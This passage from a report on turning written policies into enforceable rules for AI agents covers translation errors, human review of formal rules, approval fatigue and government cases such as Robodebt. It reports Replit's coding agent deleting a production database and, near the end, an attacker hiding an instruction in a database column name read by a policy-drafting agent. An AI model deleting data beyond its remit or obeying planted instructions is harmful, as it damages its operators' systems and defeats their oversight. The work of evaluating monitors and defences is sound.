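Five tests checked whether each graph was well formed, looking for sentences with no rule, links between the wrong kinds of item, contradictions, incomplete obligations and duplicates. They caught 11 of the 120 planted errors, or 9.2%. This rate doesn't apply to translation errors in general, because the planted errors were designed to be well formed. Some real errors aren't, as the defects in NOMOS's candidates show. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a clean validator report as evidence that a translation kept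 the original meaning.

Preventing syntax errors did little to reduce errors in meaning. When a grammar restricted the model's output to a fixed template, the share of translations that compiled rose from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the annotator's barely changed, from 44.1% to 44.5%.

A check that compared meanings did much better. Software turned each translated rule back into an English sentence, and a language model judged whether the source sentence stated it. This caught 109 of the 120 planted errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. Because the model sees the source sentence, this check can catch mistakes in the first translation that a round-trip comparison of two formulas can miss.

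On the system's own translations, the same method, with a few simple rules added, sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and found 26 of 31 real errors. It missed three of the four errors in which the translation had dropped a condition. The judge checks whether the sentence supports the rule, and a rule with a missing condition still resembles its sentence. The judge might also accept "A finance manager may issue payments from the office network", because the payment requirement contains a very similar statement.

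A correct translation can still lose a condition during export to the enforcement engine. NIST's Policy Machine, which enforces these graphs, can't check conditions such as "until registration closes", so an ordinary export grants every conditional permission at all times. This affected 98 of 715 permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving such permissions out of the export and having the application check them.

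Sometimes a clause never becomes an enforceable rule. Yu and colleagues found that their retail rules didn't specify which card may receive a refund. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a compiler for an in-car assistant. The assistant must, for example, close windows that are open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. If the compiler can't validate the action that a rule requires, it demotes the rule to advice, which a language model may discard. The checks don't flag anything where the compiler has produced no rule.

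### Translating in steps

One common remedy is to divide the translation into smaller tasks. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this with Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. In their pipeline, a model first extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from a sentence. Software compares these with a schema, and the model then writes the Rego. Software also compiles and tests the Rego and sends back any errors. They compared the pipeline with a single prompt to the same model, Claude.

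| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences attempted, of 372 | 77 | 206 |
| Passed every test, as a share of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed every test, as a share of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the reported 3.3-fold improvement comes from the pipeline attempting 2.7 times as many sentences. Where both methods produced a policy, the gain was 17 percentage points, which is still worthwhile. However, the pipeline produced no policy for 166 sentences in which the dataset's annotators had found a subject, an action and a resource.

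The single prompt's incorrect policies still compile. Given a sentence such as "Nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", the prompt often produced a default refusal and no active prohibition. That policy refuses the change on its own, but if another rule allows clinical staff to edit prescriptions, nothing overrides that rule and nurses can make the change. The single prompt produced a proper prohibition for three of eight such sentences, compared with seven for the pipeline.

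It also dropped limits such as "their own records" in three of five cases and "pending" or similar words in four of nine. The pipeline dropped none, partly because its software searches the original sentence for such phrases and flags the rule if it lacks a matching condition. The check is sensible but doesn't cover other phrases, such as "during business hours", which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy leave to future work. The results also come from very few cases.

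The tests that define success are weaker than a solver's checks. The pipeline generates them from the same extracted components as the rule, so if the extraction turns "the assigned nurse" into "any nurse", the tests will repeat the error. The software also adds missing values to a test request until it satisfies every condition in the generated rule. Passing such a test shows that the rule can allow some request, but shows little about whether it allows the right ones. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their measure reflects whether a policy works in operation, not whether it fully matches its intent, and they plan to generate tests separately.

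### Types of error and the checks that find them

No single check covers every error described here. The table pairs each type with a check that found it, or that would.

| Error | Example | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception lifts another limit | The office network allows payments at night | Over-permission | Solver with a separate check on hours |
| A name is too broad | The whole patient record instead of the medical identifier | Over-permission | Model that compares each rule with its sentence |
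| A condition is missing | "Their own records" becomes all records | Over-permission | Solver with a ceiling, or a search for known phrases |
| A prohibition is missing | Nurses can change prescriptions because another rule allows it | Over-permission | Search for an active prohibition for every "may not" |
| The schema is too coarse | Members of any band can download the album | Over-permission | Person who reviews the schema |
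| The engine can't test a condition | Students can register after registration closes | Over-permission | Comparison of the exported rules with the translation |
| A clause has no rule | A refund can go to any card | Over-permission | Separately prepared list of the policy's clauses |
| A rule tests a field the tool lacks | `recipient` instead of `recipients` | Either, depending on the engine | Comparison with the tool's definition |
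| A rule blocks its own precondition | The agent can't look up a customer before authenticating them | Over-refusal | Comparison with the tools that satisfy the rule |
| A condition is backwards | The agent can't request payment of an overdue bill | Over-refusal | Replay of successful sessions |
| A prohibition is wider than its clause | A basic economy passenger can't upgrade | Over-refusal | Review of refused calls against the whole policy |

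## Whether people can write and check rules that say what they mean

Many of the checks described so far end with a person reviewing a schema, approving a condition or comparing a translated rule with its source sentence. In AWS's guide to writing policies in ordinary language, the last of three steps is for the policy's author to verify the generated rule. These checks depend on people being able to tell a right rule from a wrong one. Researchers have tested that ability directly, though with rules for drivers, copyright owners and robots rather than AI agents.

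### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which seem easy to program because a car is either over the limit or not. The programmers all received the same data, the speed of one car over an hour-long commute and the limits along its route, and each wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed written specification.

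Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks for the task. A computer scientist and a lawyer had checked the written specification for accuracy.

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. That range covers all the programs together, so it doesn't show how much the specification helped.

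The disagreement came from questions that lawmakers had never needed to answer. A police officer with a speed gun catches a car once, but a sensor that takes one reading a second will record 300 readings if the driver is over the limit for five minutes. A programmer could have the system issue 300 tickets, treat the five minutes as one offence, or issue no ticket because police usually tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit. The test car went over the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed.

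Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts that the researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself. So the programmers could see that something was wrong with their rules once they imagined being subject to them.

An engineer who encodes a company's policy for an agent faces similar gaps, but can usually ask someone what the policy means, while the students had no legislator to consult. The students were also untrained in law, whereas a company can involve its compliance staff from the start.

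### One copyright law, several encodings

People with legal training still have this problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) had two groups of four law students in Bangladesh encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They used a logic that has symbols for obligation and permission and lets one rule override another. The students first defined "atoms", basic statements that are either true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combined them into if-then rules.

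The researchers trained the students and monitored them while they encoded three sections of the Act, then left them to encode five others independently. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on the same Act, in which three experienced coders of legislation first worked alone and later met to agree on atoms before writing their rules.

| | Same atoms | Same rules | Same rules after researchers reconciled wording |
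|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, alone | 4.3% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on atoms | 57.6% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two groups, independently | 46.8% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Two groups, trained and monitored | 88.9% | 86.7% | about 97% |

The 0% agreement overstates how much the coders differed, because an exact comparison counts it as disagreement when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two. But even after the researchers reconciled such differences, the coders who had worked alone agreed on only about one rule in six.

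The second row matters most for agents because an agreed set of atoms serves the same purpose as a schema. Agreeing on the vocabulary made the coders' atoms much more similar, but their rules still rarely matched. A team therefore still has to work out its policy after agreeing on a schema.

The last row is harder to interpret. The trained groups encoded different sections from the ones they later did independently, so those sections may have been easier. The researchers were also watching, and could have steered both groups towards the same answer. Even groups that agree can both be wrong, since people with the same training can share a misreading. With eight students in one experiment and three coders in the other, none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for other teams.

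Companies have one advantage over these coders. If two people encoded the same policy separately in Cedar, a solver would find requests on which the two versions give different decisions. Both people might still make the same mistake, but differences in style would no longer obscure a difference in interpretation.

### Writing rules about sequences

Rules that depend on earlier events cause more specific mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard notation for rules about sequences. Its main operators are G ("always from now on"), F ("at some point from now on"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience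 had some knowledge of LTL.

They asked people to write formulas from English sentences and to put formulas into English:

| Participants | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when reading one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on an applied logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing was to leave out an "always". Suppose a company wants an agent never to email outsiders once it has read the customer database. In LTL this is

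G(*read* → G ¬*email*)

where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Someone who forgets the second G writes

G(*read* → ¬*email*)

This formula forbids an email only at the step where the agent reads the database, so it blocks nothing if the agent makes one tool call at a time. Yet the formula is well-formed and resembles the sentence "if the agent reads the database, it must not email outsiders".

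People also misread "until". About half of the 57 students thought that "Red until Green" could be true even if Green never happened, as it can in everyday English. A clerk who waits until the director replies has done nothing wrong if no reply comes. In LTL, the corresponding formula is false unless the reply eventually arrives, and a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot guarantee that it will arrive.

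English keywords can make such mistakes more likely. The course used a version of LTL that wrote X as `after`, and the students read the word in its ordinary sense. Greenman and colleagues changed it to `next_state`, and their later data suggest that the change helped. Cedar's `unless` carries a similar risk, as the finance director's payment rule showed.

Some of the wrong formulas were fair readings of an unclear sentence. "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on now or later, or that it must be off first and then come on. In the first of these groups, 18 responses matched a reading other than the intended one. After the questions were reworded, only one response among the researchers did so, and none in the final group. But the final group still got 47% of its formulas wrong, so ambiguity wasn't the main problem.

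These results apply most directly to rules about a session's history, such as Dogwood's. Plain Cedar has no "always" or "until", so people writing rules in it can't make these mistakes. The students were also told to check only the syntax of their formulas. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that tools for exploring what a formula means might have reduced the errors.

People in every group were more reliable at reading than at writing, which gives some support to having a model or a specialist draft a rule and someone else review it. But in the reading task, people only had to say what a short formula meant, while a reviewer also has to decide whether the rule is good enough for its purpose.

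### Judging what a rule allows

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested that harder task with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. For example, G[470,491](*z* < 1.69) means *z* must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team. The participant saw the starting positions and a set of rules for blue, and had to choose between three answers:

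- Every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- Some plan obeys the rules and still loses.

On average, people got 45% right, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so someone who judged every one valid would have scored about 50%.

People mostly judged the rules correctly when the rules guaranteed a win. They were mostly wrong when the rules permitted a losing plan, usually because they approved the rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer with the same habit would check that an agent's rules allow ordinary payments but not look for bad payments the rules also allow, and so would miss that the rules are too permissive.

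People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely, and they were just as confident when wrong as when right. An organisation therefore can't treat an expert reviewer's confidence as a sign that a rule is correct.

Siu and colleagues had also looked for evidence behind the common claim that formal rules are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers on temporal logic that made such claims, but none had tested them on anyone other than the authors.

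This weakens, but doesn't defeat, the argument from supporters of hand-written rules that people can at least inspect a formal rule, because the task differs from most policy reviews. The participants were all new to the game, earned only 67 cents for a correct answer, and had no solver. They also had to judge whether blue would finish its task, whereas a policy engine's rules only have to keep an agent from doing something unacceptable.

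A finance director also understands payments, but that may help less than one would expect. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and others, in which trained computer scientists read rules written in Z, a specification language. When a rule referred to familiar things, they tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. A director who knows that the company never pays at night might likewise overlook a rule that allows it.

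### Aids for reviewers

Designers of policy tools have several ways to make review easier. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Aid | What is known about its effect on people |
|---|---|
| Plain-English version of the formula | Siu and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy over the raw formula |
| Decision tree | The same experiment found no significant gain |
| One small statement at a time | AutoCedar's evaluation used language models as reviewers, so it measured no effect on people |
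| Concrete examples, including counterexamples | Siu and colleagues and Greenman and colleagues suggest examples but did not test them |
| Log-only mode | AWS's recommendation is advice, not an experimental result |

The result for plain English is surprising, because participants preferred that format and several complained about the symbols. The plain-English version spelled out each symbol in words and put each condition on its own line, so unfamiliar notation was probably not the main obstacle. People could read the conditions but struggled to work out what they allowed together. With 62 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit from plain English.

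A freer paraphrase might do better if it stated a consequence, such as "any invoice at any time from the office network", but the experiment didn't include any like this.

Small statements should reduce how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. Siu and colleagues' data support this only weakly: people made slightly more errors on longer and more deeply nested rules, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. If nobody checks how the statements combine, a reviewer could also approve each of the two permissions without noticing that together they allow the payment at night. AutoCedar reduces this risk by having software combine the approved statements.

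The indirect evidence for using concrete examples is better. Greenman and colleagues also showed people a single sequence of events and asked whether it satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, where people had to consider every possible plan. The comparison is loose, since Greenman's participants all had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. These participants also found it harder to recognise a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

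Greenman and colleagues suggest asking for one sequence that satisfies a formula and one that doesn't. They thought of this after several people read a formula as meaning that a red light would blink forever. The formula said that if the light was on, it had to go off at the next step and come back on at the one after, but it never required the light to come on at all. Anyone looking for unexpected sequences that satisfied the formula might have thought of a light that always stays off.

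To counter the bias towards approval, Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several rules and asking which one is right. A solver could add a concrete example by finding a request on which the narrow and broad versions of the payment rule differ. The director would then answer a question such as "At 9:40 p.m., the agent wants to pay an unapproved invoice from the office. Should it?" The director wouldn't have to read either rule, and couldn't just answer "looks fine". Someone, or some program, would still have to write both versions first.

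Running a rule in log-only mode also lets people check real cases instead of formulas. But they still need to know what the rule should have done. A log may contain thousands of correct decisions, and a payment that the rule should have refused can look like any other. In the speed-limit experiment, programmers could test their programs on an hour of real driving, and some noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The finished programs still disagreed enormously.

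### Approval fatigue

Instead of asking people to judge rules, an organisation could ask them to approve each action. Answering "Pay this invoice now?" requires no formal logic, and the question comes with all the facts of the case. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 requested approval while the agent was working.

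Approval fatigue limits this approach: people approve requests with less and less thought as the requests accumulate. A single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts for file changes, commands and calls to other services. Nearly all are harmless, so a person who approves everything is nearly always right and gets little practice at refusing. Wang and colleagues compare this with browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users clicked through without reading. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% as a session went on.

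More prompts can therefore mean less protection. Let *c* be the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, and *r* the chance that the person refuses such an action when asked. The share that the person stops is

*c* × *r*

If a system asks about every action, *c* is 1, and if its tired user refuses 5% of the dangerous ones, it stops 5% of them. A system that asks only about the riskiest actions might cover 60% of dangerous actions (an invented figure) and keep *r* at 17%, which would stop about 10%. Both results are poor, but the second system does better with far fewer questions. However, it needs a rule or a model to choose the questions, and any dangerous action it fails to select goes ahead without the user seeing it.

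Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions. A user who clicks it creates a permanent permission, usually to dismiss a prompt and without reading what the permission covers. Wang and colleagues note that these permissions accumulate, and they found no product with a principled way to narrow them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which they trace to settings that gave the agent access to live data during development work.

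Wang and colleagues conclude that people should express their intent directly, because a rule such as "allow reading in the project folder" is exact and a model doesn't have to infer anything. This is convincing for a rule that names one folder, but direct expression only removes the model's guesswork, and people can still write the wrong rule. Wang and colleagues also describe formal policy languages as inaccessible to ordinary users, and the experiments with LTL show that even people with training often write something other than what they mean.

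Questions that ask for information may use people's attention better than requests for approval, because people can't answer a question like "Which account should receive the payment?" with a reflexive yes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could ask users to clarify an incomplete task succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't. The experiment measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether asking questions prevented harm.

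## Who writes the rules and whose intent they carry

Fidelity is how closely a rule matches what its authors meant, which is simplest to judge when there is only one author. In the payment example, the finance director wrote the policy and could answer questions about it. In practice, several parties usually shape what an agent may do, and they may want different things, so a rule can match one party's intent exactly and defeat another's.

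### The parties

| Party | What it contributes | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Policy for everyone who acts on its behalf | The agent pays only approved invoices |
| Developer | The agent's instructions, tools and schema | Invoices have an `approved` field but no `paid` field |
| User | The task at hand | "Pay Acme today" |
| Translating model | A reading of each unclear sentence | The office network lifts the limit on hours too |
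| Vendor | Default settings and the limits of the rule language | Rules can check only the last 24 hours of a session |
| People affected | Usually nothing | A supplier waits for money that the engine won't release |

The developer and the vendor shape the rules without having to write any policy, so they are easy to overlook. If the developer's schema has no `paid` field, the organisation can't write a plain Cedar rule against paying an invoice twice. The vendor's defaults apply to every customer who doesn't change them. In spring 2026, for example, OpenAI's Codex ran in a container without network access, while another coding agent, Aider, had no such restriction.

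The people affected by a rule often have the most to lose. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess disabled residents' needs at home and hired a software company to automate decisions about their care. The system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants whose work involves people other than the user. It describes proposals, mostly ideas for future work, to let participants veto commitments an assistant would make on their behalf.

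### Trusting the organisation rather than the user

Microsoft researchers have proposed an explicit ranking of these parties. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, take an agent's trusted intent from three sources:

- Organisational intent, *O*, covers company policy, legal duties and security requirements.
- Role intent, *R*, covers the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does.
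- Developer intent, *D*, covers the agent's instructions, tools and expected workflows.

When the sources conflict, the order of precedence is

*O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D*

A lower source can fill in details that a higher one leaves open, but it can't authorise anything a higher one prohibits. The user's request is untrusted. It might be legitimate, mistaken or malicious, so the system checks it against the other three sources.

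A language model condenses the three sources into an Intent Profile, which describes the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and boundaries. A run preserves intent if every action in it is consistent with the profile, given the context in which the agent takes that action.

This standard is stricter than a list of permitted tools. Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent to email a job application to another company. The agent is allowed to send email, the employee wants it sent, and no attacker is involved. A check that only compares the agent's actions with the request would allow the email, but under the profile, the task is outside the agent's purpose.

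Most systems that generate rules for each task start from the user's request instead, and Google's judge also checks each tool call against that request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) develops this position most fully, treating the user, or the person whose data the agent handles, as the source of legitimate authority. Every later action should trace back to something that person delegated, and they should be able to contest the action afterwards. The organisation running the agent can still prohibit what a user asks for.

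Both approaches therefore let the organisation refuse a request. They differ over actions the organisation allows but the user didn't ask for. If the user says "Pay Acme" and the agent pays an approved invoice from a different supplier, it has exceeded what the user delegated. Under Copty and colleagues' definition, the same payment preserves intent unless the profile requires the agent to follow the user's request.

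A system can also require both kinds of authority. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the party for whom the agent acts declares a ceiling on its authority. Policies from the organisation, regulators or the owners of the data can reduce the agent's authority but never raise it above that ceiling. If *U* is the set of actions the user has delegated and *T* is the set that the other parties' policies allow, the agent may act only within

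*U* ∩ *T*

This would stop both the job application and the payment to the wrong supplier. It would also block any useful action that either side forgot to include.

Copty and colleagues tested their profiles on 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. A classifier had to sort each interaction into one of four groups: legitimate, innocent but outside the agent's purpose, deliberate misuse, or attack. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

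| Information given to the classifier | Average F1 over the four groups | F1 for innocent requests outside the agent's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43% | 2% |
| Also the three sources in full | 45% | 8% |
| The interaction and the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

The second and third rows use the same sources, so the gain came from organising the information. However, the same model extracted the profiles and filtered the test's generated interactions for quality. Both steps may therefore reflect the same interpretation of what falls within a role, which would make the profiles look better than they are.

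A second experiment used more than 10,000 recorded runs from the AgentDojo test suite. Each monitor scored every run on how likely it was that an attack had succeeded. The profile-based monitor ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, which judges the agent against the user's request. At a fixed threshold, about a quarter of the profile-based monitor's alarms were false, compared with about 4% of AlignmentCheck's.

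AgentDojo assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when the user and the organisation disagree. Only the synthetic interactions test that case. In those interactions, using the profile to rewrite or block inputs raised the share of innocent out-of-scope requests that the agent refused from 49% to 85%, while success on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%. A model simulated the agent's responses, so no agent carried out the requests.

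Ranking the organisation first is reasonable when an employee uses a company's agent at work, but harder to defend when the user is a customer. A travel company could instruct its agent to recommend the company's own hotels and never mention cheaper ones. An agent that hid a cheaper hotel would then fully preserve intent under the definition, which doesn't include the customer's interests.

### Who writes policy in practice

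The survey of agent security by Wang and colleagues also recorded who writes the rules. It covered 59 academic papers, 21 deployed systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026.

The survey reports that 14 of the 21 systems let someone write policy, but this is probably an overcount. The detailed list has 14 entries but only 11 products, because Claude Code appears three times and the coding tool Cursor twice. If the list is complete, about half of the products let someone write policy, rather than two-thirds.

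Developers and administrators write most of the formal rules in both the papers and the products. None of the 13 papers that propose a way to specify a policy has end users write it, but end users do write the rules in four of the 14 product entries. Two are prose files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, that the agent has to enforce on itself. The other two are a list of blocked commands and a set of command-line options, which ordinary software enforces.

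A user can block a named command without writing a program, as the second pair shows, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that end users can't get reliable enforcement without becoming developers. But their conclusion holds for wishes that need conditions, such as "don't email clients about prices until I've checked them". A user can write that sentence in a prose file, which the system may not follow, or ask a developer for a rule.

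In four papers, a model wrote policy for a person to review, while the survey found no deployed system that worked this way. But companies could already buy model-written policy before the survey's cut-off. AWS made its translation of ordinary language into Cedar generally available on 3 March 2026. The survey lists Amazon's agent platform only under rules that administrators write in a console, perhaps because AWS's announcement doesn't mention a review step.

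Wang and colleagues argue from their findings that people can't be removed from security decisions. One reason they give is that a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify every limit the user cares about, and a better model can't recover a fact that nobody supplied. They also argue that guarding an agent with a judge model is circular, since attackers can manipulate both. Finally, they treat the 21 systems as a natural experiment in which companies working independently all kept people involved, and none relied on a model to infer the user's intent and check actions against it.

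The point about missing information is the strongest, and later evidence supports it. When Yang and colleagues tested the judges in three coding agents, most of the harmful approvals broke limits that the user never stated. The circularity is only partial, because a developer can hide an attacker's text from the judge, as Anthropic does.

The natural experiment is much weaker evidence, because companies can deploy a design for reasons other than how well it works. Approval prompts are cheap to build and make the user responsible for whatever follows, and companies copy one another's designs. The survey didn't compare the number of incidents under different designs, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the human controls in these products as broken.

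Later releases have also changed the pattern. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a judge model handles most approvals. *AuthorityLens* (September 2026) lists "Approve for me" as one of three modes in Codex. Google's preview service checks tool calls against the user's request, a method close to the one the survey found in no product. AWS's Greenlight, also in preview, drafts rules from a company's documents and logs.

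All of these products still depend on something a person wrote, which is consistent with the argument about missing information. They also show that people can supply the intent without approving each action, so the argument for keeping people involved doesn't justify approval prompts.

### Every ban is a veto

When several parties write rules for the same engine, the convention for settling conflicts determines whose wishes prevail. Most descriptions present deny-overrides as a safety measure, but it also lets any party block what the others permit.

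Suppose that, after a fraud, a company's security team forbids payments to any bank account that the company added less than 30 days ago. The finance director separately permits payments for urgent repairs that the director has approved. In Cedar:

```
// Security team
forbid (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
when { resource.accountAgeDays < 30 };

// Finance director
permit (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
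when { resource.urgentRepair && resource.directorApproved };
```

On Saturday night a pipe bursts in the warehouse. The only plumber available is new to the company and wants a deposit before starting. The director approves the invoice and asks the agent to pay it. Both rules match, so the engine refuses. The director can't change the result by adding more permissions. The payment can go through only if someone changes the security team's rule, for example by adding `unless { resource.directorApproved }`.

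The general case is easy to write down. If author *i* permits the set of requests *P*ᵢ and forbids the set *F*ᵢ, the engine allows

*R* = (*P*₁ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ) \ (*F*₁ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ)

where the backslash means "except for". Once a request is in *F*₁, nothing that authors 2 to *n* write can put it into *R*. Everyone who can write a prohibition therefore holds a veto, and nobody can grant an exception to another author's ban.

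This arrangement keeps existing bans in force even if an attacker or a careless colleague gains the power to write permissions. Refusing a payment is also usually easier to undo than making one. But the bans add up. If five departments each mistakenly forbid a different 2% of legitimate requests, the engine refuses 10% of them, even though each department's own rules handle 98% of them correctly.

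Deny-overrides also ignores rank. If a junior developer can write a `forbid`, it overrides a permission from the board. Under Copty and colleagues' order of precedence, the organisation's explicit permission would presumably override the developer's `forbid`. ActPlane's layers work like deny-overrides in this respect, because each agent can only tighten the rules it inherits. A company that wants rank to matter in Cedar has to control who may write `forbid` rules, or agree on an exception that every `forbid` must include.

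XACML, an older rule language, offers the opposite convention, permit-overrides. It would let the plumber's payment through, but it would also let anyone who can write a permission cancel the security team's fraud rule. Each convention favors one of the two departments, and the plumber has no say under either.

The `unless` clause is the usual compromise. It lets the security team delegate a specific exception to the director and keep the rest of its ban. But anyone who can set the `directorApproved` field can then make exceptions, and that may include an administrator of the invoice database or the agent itself.

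### Colorado's benefits system

Governments were turning written policy into software long before language models, and their experience shows how much programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code. Colorado introduced a computer system in September 2004 to decide who qualified for medical benefits and food stamps. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it.

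| What the system did | Type of error |
|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law imposed | Over-refusal |
| Refused Medicaid to some pregnant women | Over-refusal |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Over-refusal |
| Gave food stamps to students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week | Over-permission |

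The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised its results. Citron attributes the failure of this review to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Even errors that people noticed could last for years. The income limit for cancer patients remained for about two years after newspapers reported it. Meanwhile, staff entered false data to get correct results, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

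Citron argues that programmers who change a rule while translating it are making policy, whether or not they mean to. They have no authority from the legislature to do this, and the public has no chance to comment. For example, the system asked whether each food stamp applicant was a "beggar", a question no federal or state policy required. Citron requested the records behind the system's rules but received only lists of corrections, which didn't show whether a programmer or an official had added the question.

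Some of the damage came from ordinary bad management. The state piloted the system in a few counties for only 20 days, and the contractor didn't test the rules for mistakes in policy. A company that translates its policies with a language model can avoid both failures. Caseworkers also deferred to the computer, and a company may find that problem harder to avoid, since reviewers of formal rules tend to approve what they see too.

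### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is often told as another story of bad code, but the problem started before any programmer was involved. The scheme looked for people on income support who had earned more than they reported. People reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had figures for the whole year. The system divided a person's annual earnings, *Y*, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared

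*Y* / 26

with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Someone might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed support for the other half. Their annual earnings of $26,000 averaged $1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on support, but the system calculated that they had failed to report $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. Unless they could show otherwise, the government demanded money back. In late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

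The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that this averaging method didn't follow the calculation required by social security law. The software applied it as officials had planned, so comparing the code with their plan would have revealed no error. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the automation as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

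The officials' plan differed from what ministers had approved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 left out both the averaging and the social services department's advice that it was unlawful. The anti-corruption body concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled that department's officers while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation cleared the scheme, and averaging continued until 2019.

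In Colorado, the translators changed the policy by mistake, and a careful comparison with the law could have caught their errors. In Australia, people with authority over the system chose a rule that the law didn't allow, and the people who approved it didn't know what they were approving. *M*, the set of outcomes the rule was meant to produce, was different for the officials, Cabinet and Parliament, and most of the harm came from accurately implementing the officials' *M*.

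The Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such schemes, consult groups that represent the people affected, give those people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

### What a rule's recorded source and author establish

Some translation tools keep the source sentence next to each formal rule, and an organisation can also record who drafted the rule, who approved it, and which rule decided each request. Citron recommends such audit trails for government systems, together with test cases written by independent policy experts. Each kind of record answers a limited question:

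| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | Which part of the written policy the rule came from | That the rule and the sentence mean the same thing |
| Drafter | Which person or model wrote the text | Who decided that the rule should apply |
| Approver | Who made the rule binding, and when | That this person understood it or knew the relevant facts |
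| Decision log | Which rule and which facts led to a refusal | That the facts were true |

A record of each rule's drafter and source sentence would probably have identified who added Colorado's "beggar" question, and would have shown at once that the question had no basis in policy. For Robodebt, a record of approvers would have named Cabinet, which is accurate but misleading.

If a model drafts a rule and a person approves it, the person is the author for accountability purposes. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, define the author as whoever makes a rule binding, regardless of who wrote the text. They study networks in which companies exchange trade documents under contract, and design the publishing software so that an agent can draft a policy but can't publish one without a person's approval. The agent can still influence what the person approves. For instance, an attacker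 might hide an instruction in the name of a database column that the agent reads while drafting the policy.

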